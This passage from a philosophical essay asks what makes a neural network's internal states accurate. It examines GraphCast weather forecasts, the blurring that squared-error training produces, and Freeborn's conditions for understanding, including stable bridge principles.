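The revised paper's main example is GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network from Google DeepMind. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. According to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and in 2023 it beat the best operational forecasting system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast learned from past weather alone, without the equations of physics that conventional systems use to calculate the weather.

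Quasi-representations could contribute to this success. If a storm is crossing the Atlantic, some pattern of activations may track its centre, and later layers may use that pattern to predict the wind on the Irish coast. The pattern would be an accurate representation of the storm's position if it were about the storm. Researchers could test whether GraphCast works this way by shifting the pattern westwards and checking whether the predicted winds arrive later.

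We have some reason to expect GraphCast to track features of the atmosphere, even without looking inside it. Kieval lists it with AlphaFold 2 among the successful networks whose designers tailored the architecture to the task. He would count this tailoring as support for its accuracy beyond the support its predictions give. AI World reports that Huawei's Pangu-Weather reached a similar level of performance with a different design, which builds in assumptions about positions on the Earth. The two networks may have found the same intermediate quantities, but their similar results don't establish that, just as we couldn't tell from equal scores whether a network used the clock or the pizza algorithm.

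It is not obvious whether GraphCast's target is the atmosphere or the *reanalysis* it was trained on, a reconstruction of past weather that scientists make by combining observations with a physical model. Over parts of the ocean with few instruments, the reanalysis depends heavily on the physical model. If that model is wrong there, a network that reproduces the error would be accurate about the reanalysis but inaccurate about the atmosphere.

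GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, which raises another possibility. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on either town A or town B, with equal probability, and none on the other. A forecast of 40 for A and 0 for B has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 40² + 40² = 3,200 if it is wrong, for an average of 1,600. A forecast of 20 for both towns has an error of 20² + 20² = 800 either way. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though the storm will not rain on both towns.

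The blurred forecast is wrong about the rain in both towns, but exactly right about the average rainfall over the possible outcomes. Richards's review of GraphCast and similar models, *Foundational Deep Learning Models for Global Weather Forecasting*, identifies tensions between high average skill and forecasters' confidence, and between physical plausibility and limited resolution. Blurring can cause such tensions. A farmer deciding how much water to store may want the average, while an engineer preparing for a flood needs to know that 40 millimetres could fall on one town. GraphCast's excellent average scores are strong evidence that it gets a great deal right, but the engineer can't rely on them until she knows whether it is right about the average or about how much rain could fall on one town.

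### Links that hold when conditions change

Freeborn requires more than success. His conditions are for understanding, but they also apply to accuracy. He holds that a system understands a property of a target, to some degree, if it has an adequate internal model of real regularities in the target, stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions.

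He takes his standard for a real regularity from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who requires a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list and predicts data clearly better than chance. A list of 1,000 measured falling times doesn't qualify, however accurate it is, but a short formula that generates them does. This standard rules out pure memorisation at the start, whereas with the no miracles argument, ruling it out depends on the choice of tests.

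Bridge principles link states of the internal model to states of the world. For instance, one unit's activation might always rise with the distance between two residues. People don't have to have discovered the link, so a system could meet Freeborn's conditions before anyone knew how. To that extent he can agree with Rowbottom and his co-authors. But anyone who claims that a particular network meets the conditions has to name the property it understands and give some reason to think the link is stable, and it is hard to test whether a link holds without knowing what it connects.

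The wolf classifier met the prediction condition on its training photographs, where its internal state was perfectly linked to wolves. That link broke when a husky stood in snow, while the link to pale backgrounds held. So we can compare possible targets by how stable their links are when conditions change. This comparison tends to favour the proxy, though, because whatever the network actually responds to will have the most stable link to its internal state. We can use Freeborn's condition to show that the classifier doesn't understand wolves, but not to decide whether it is making mistakes about wolves or none about pale backgrounds, because that depends on its task.

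Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often understand their targets, but in a fractured way. Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and their competence is spread over many pieces that each work locally, with few general principles uniting them. If so, "accurate overall" could be a misleading description of a network. Suppose a network is right 99 per cent of the time on each of nine kinds of protein and 20 per cent of the time on a tenth. If there are equal numbers of each kind, its overall accuracy is about 91 per cent, which suggests a single, fairly good model of proteins. A biologist working on the tenth kind would be much better off knowing the network's accuracy on each kind.

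Freeborn leaves language models for later. He thinks we should first ask whether they understand human language, and only then whether that gives them an understanding of the world, because each question needs its own bridge principles and its own evidence. Separating the two questions would also help with the no miracles argument. A model's success in continuing sentences is a good reason to think it has much of the language right. To infer that it also has the world right, we would need a record of success on questions where what people usually write is false.
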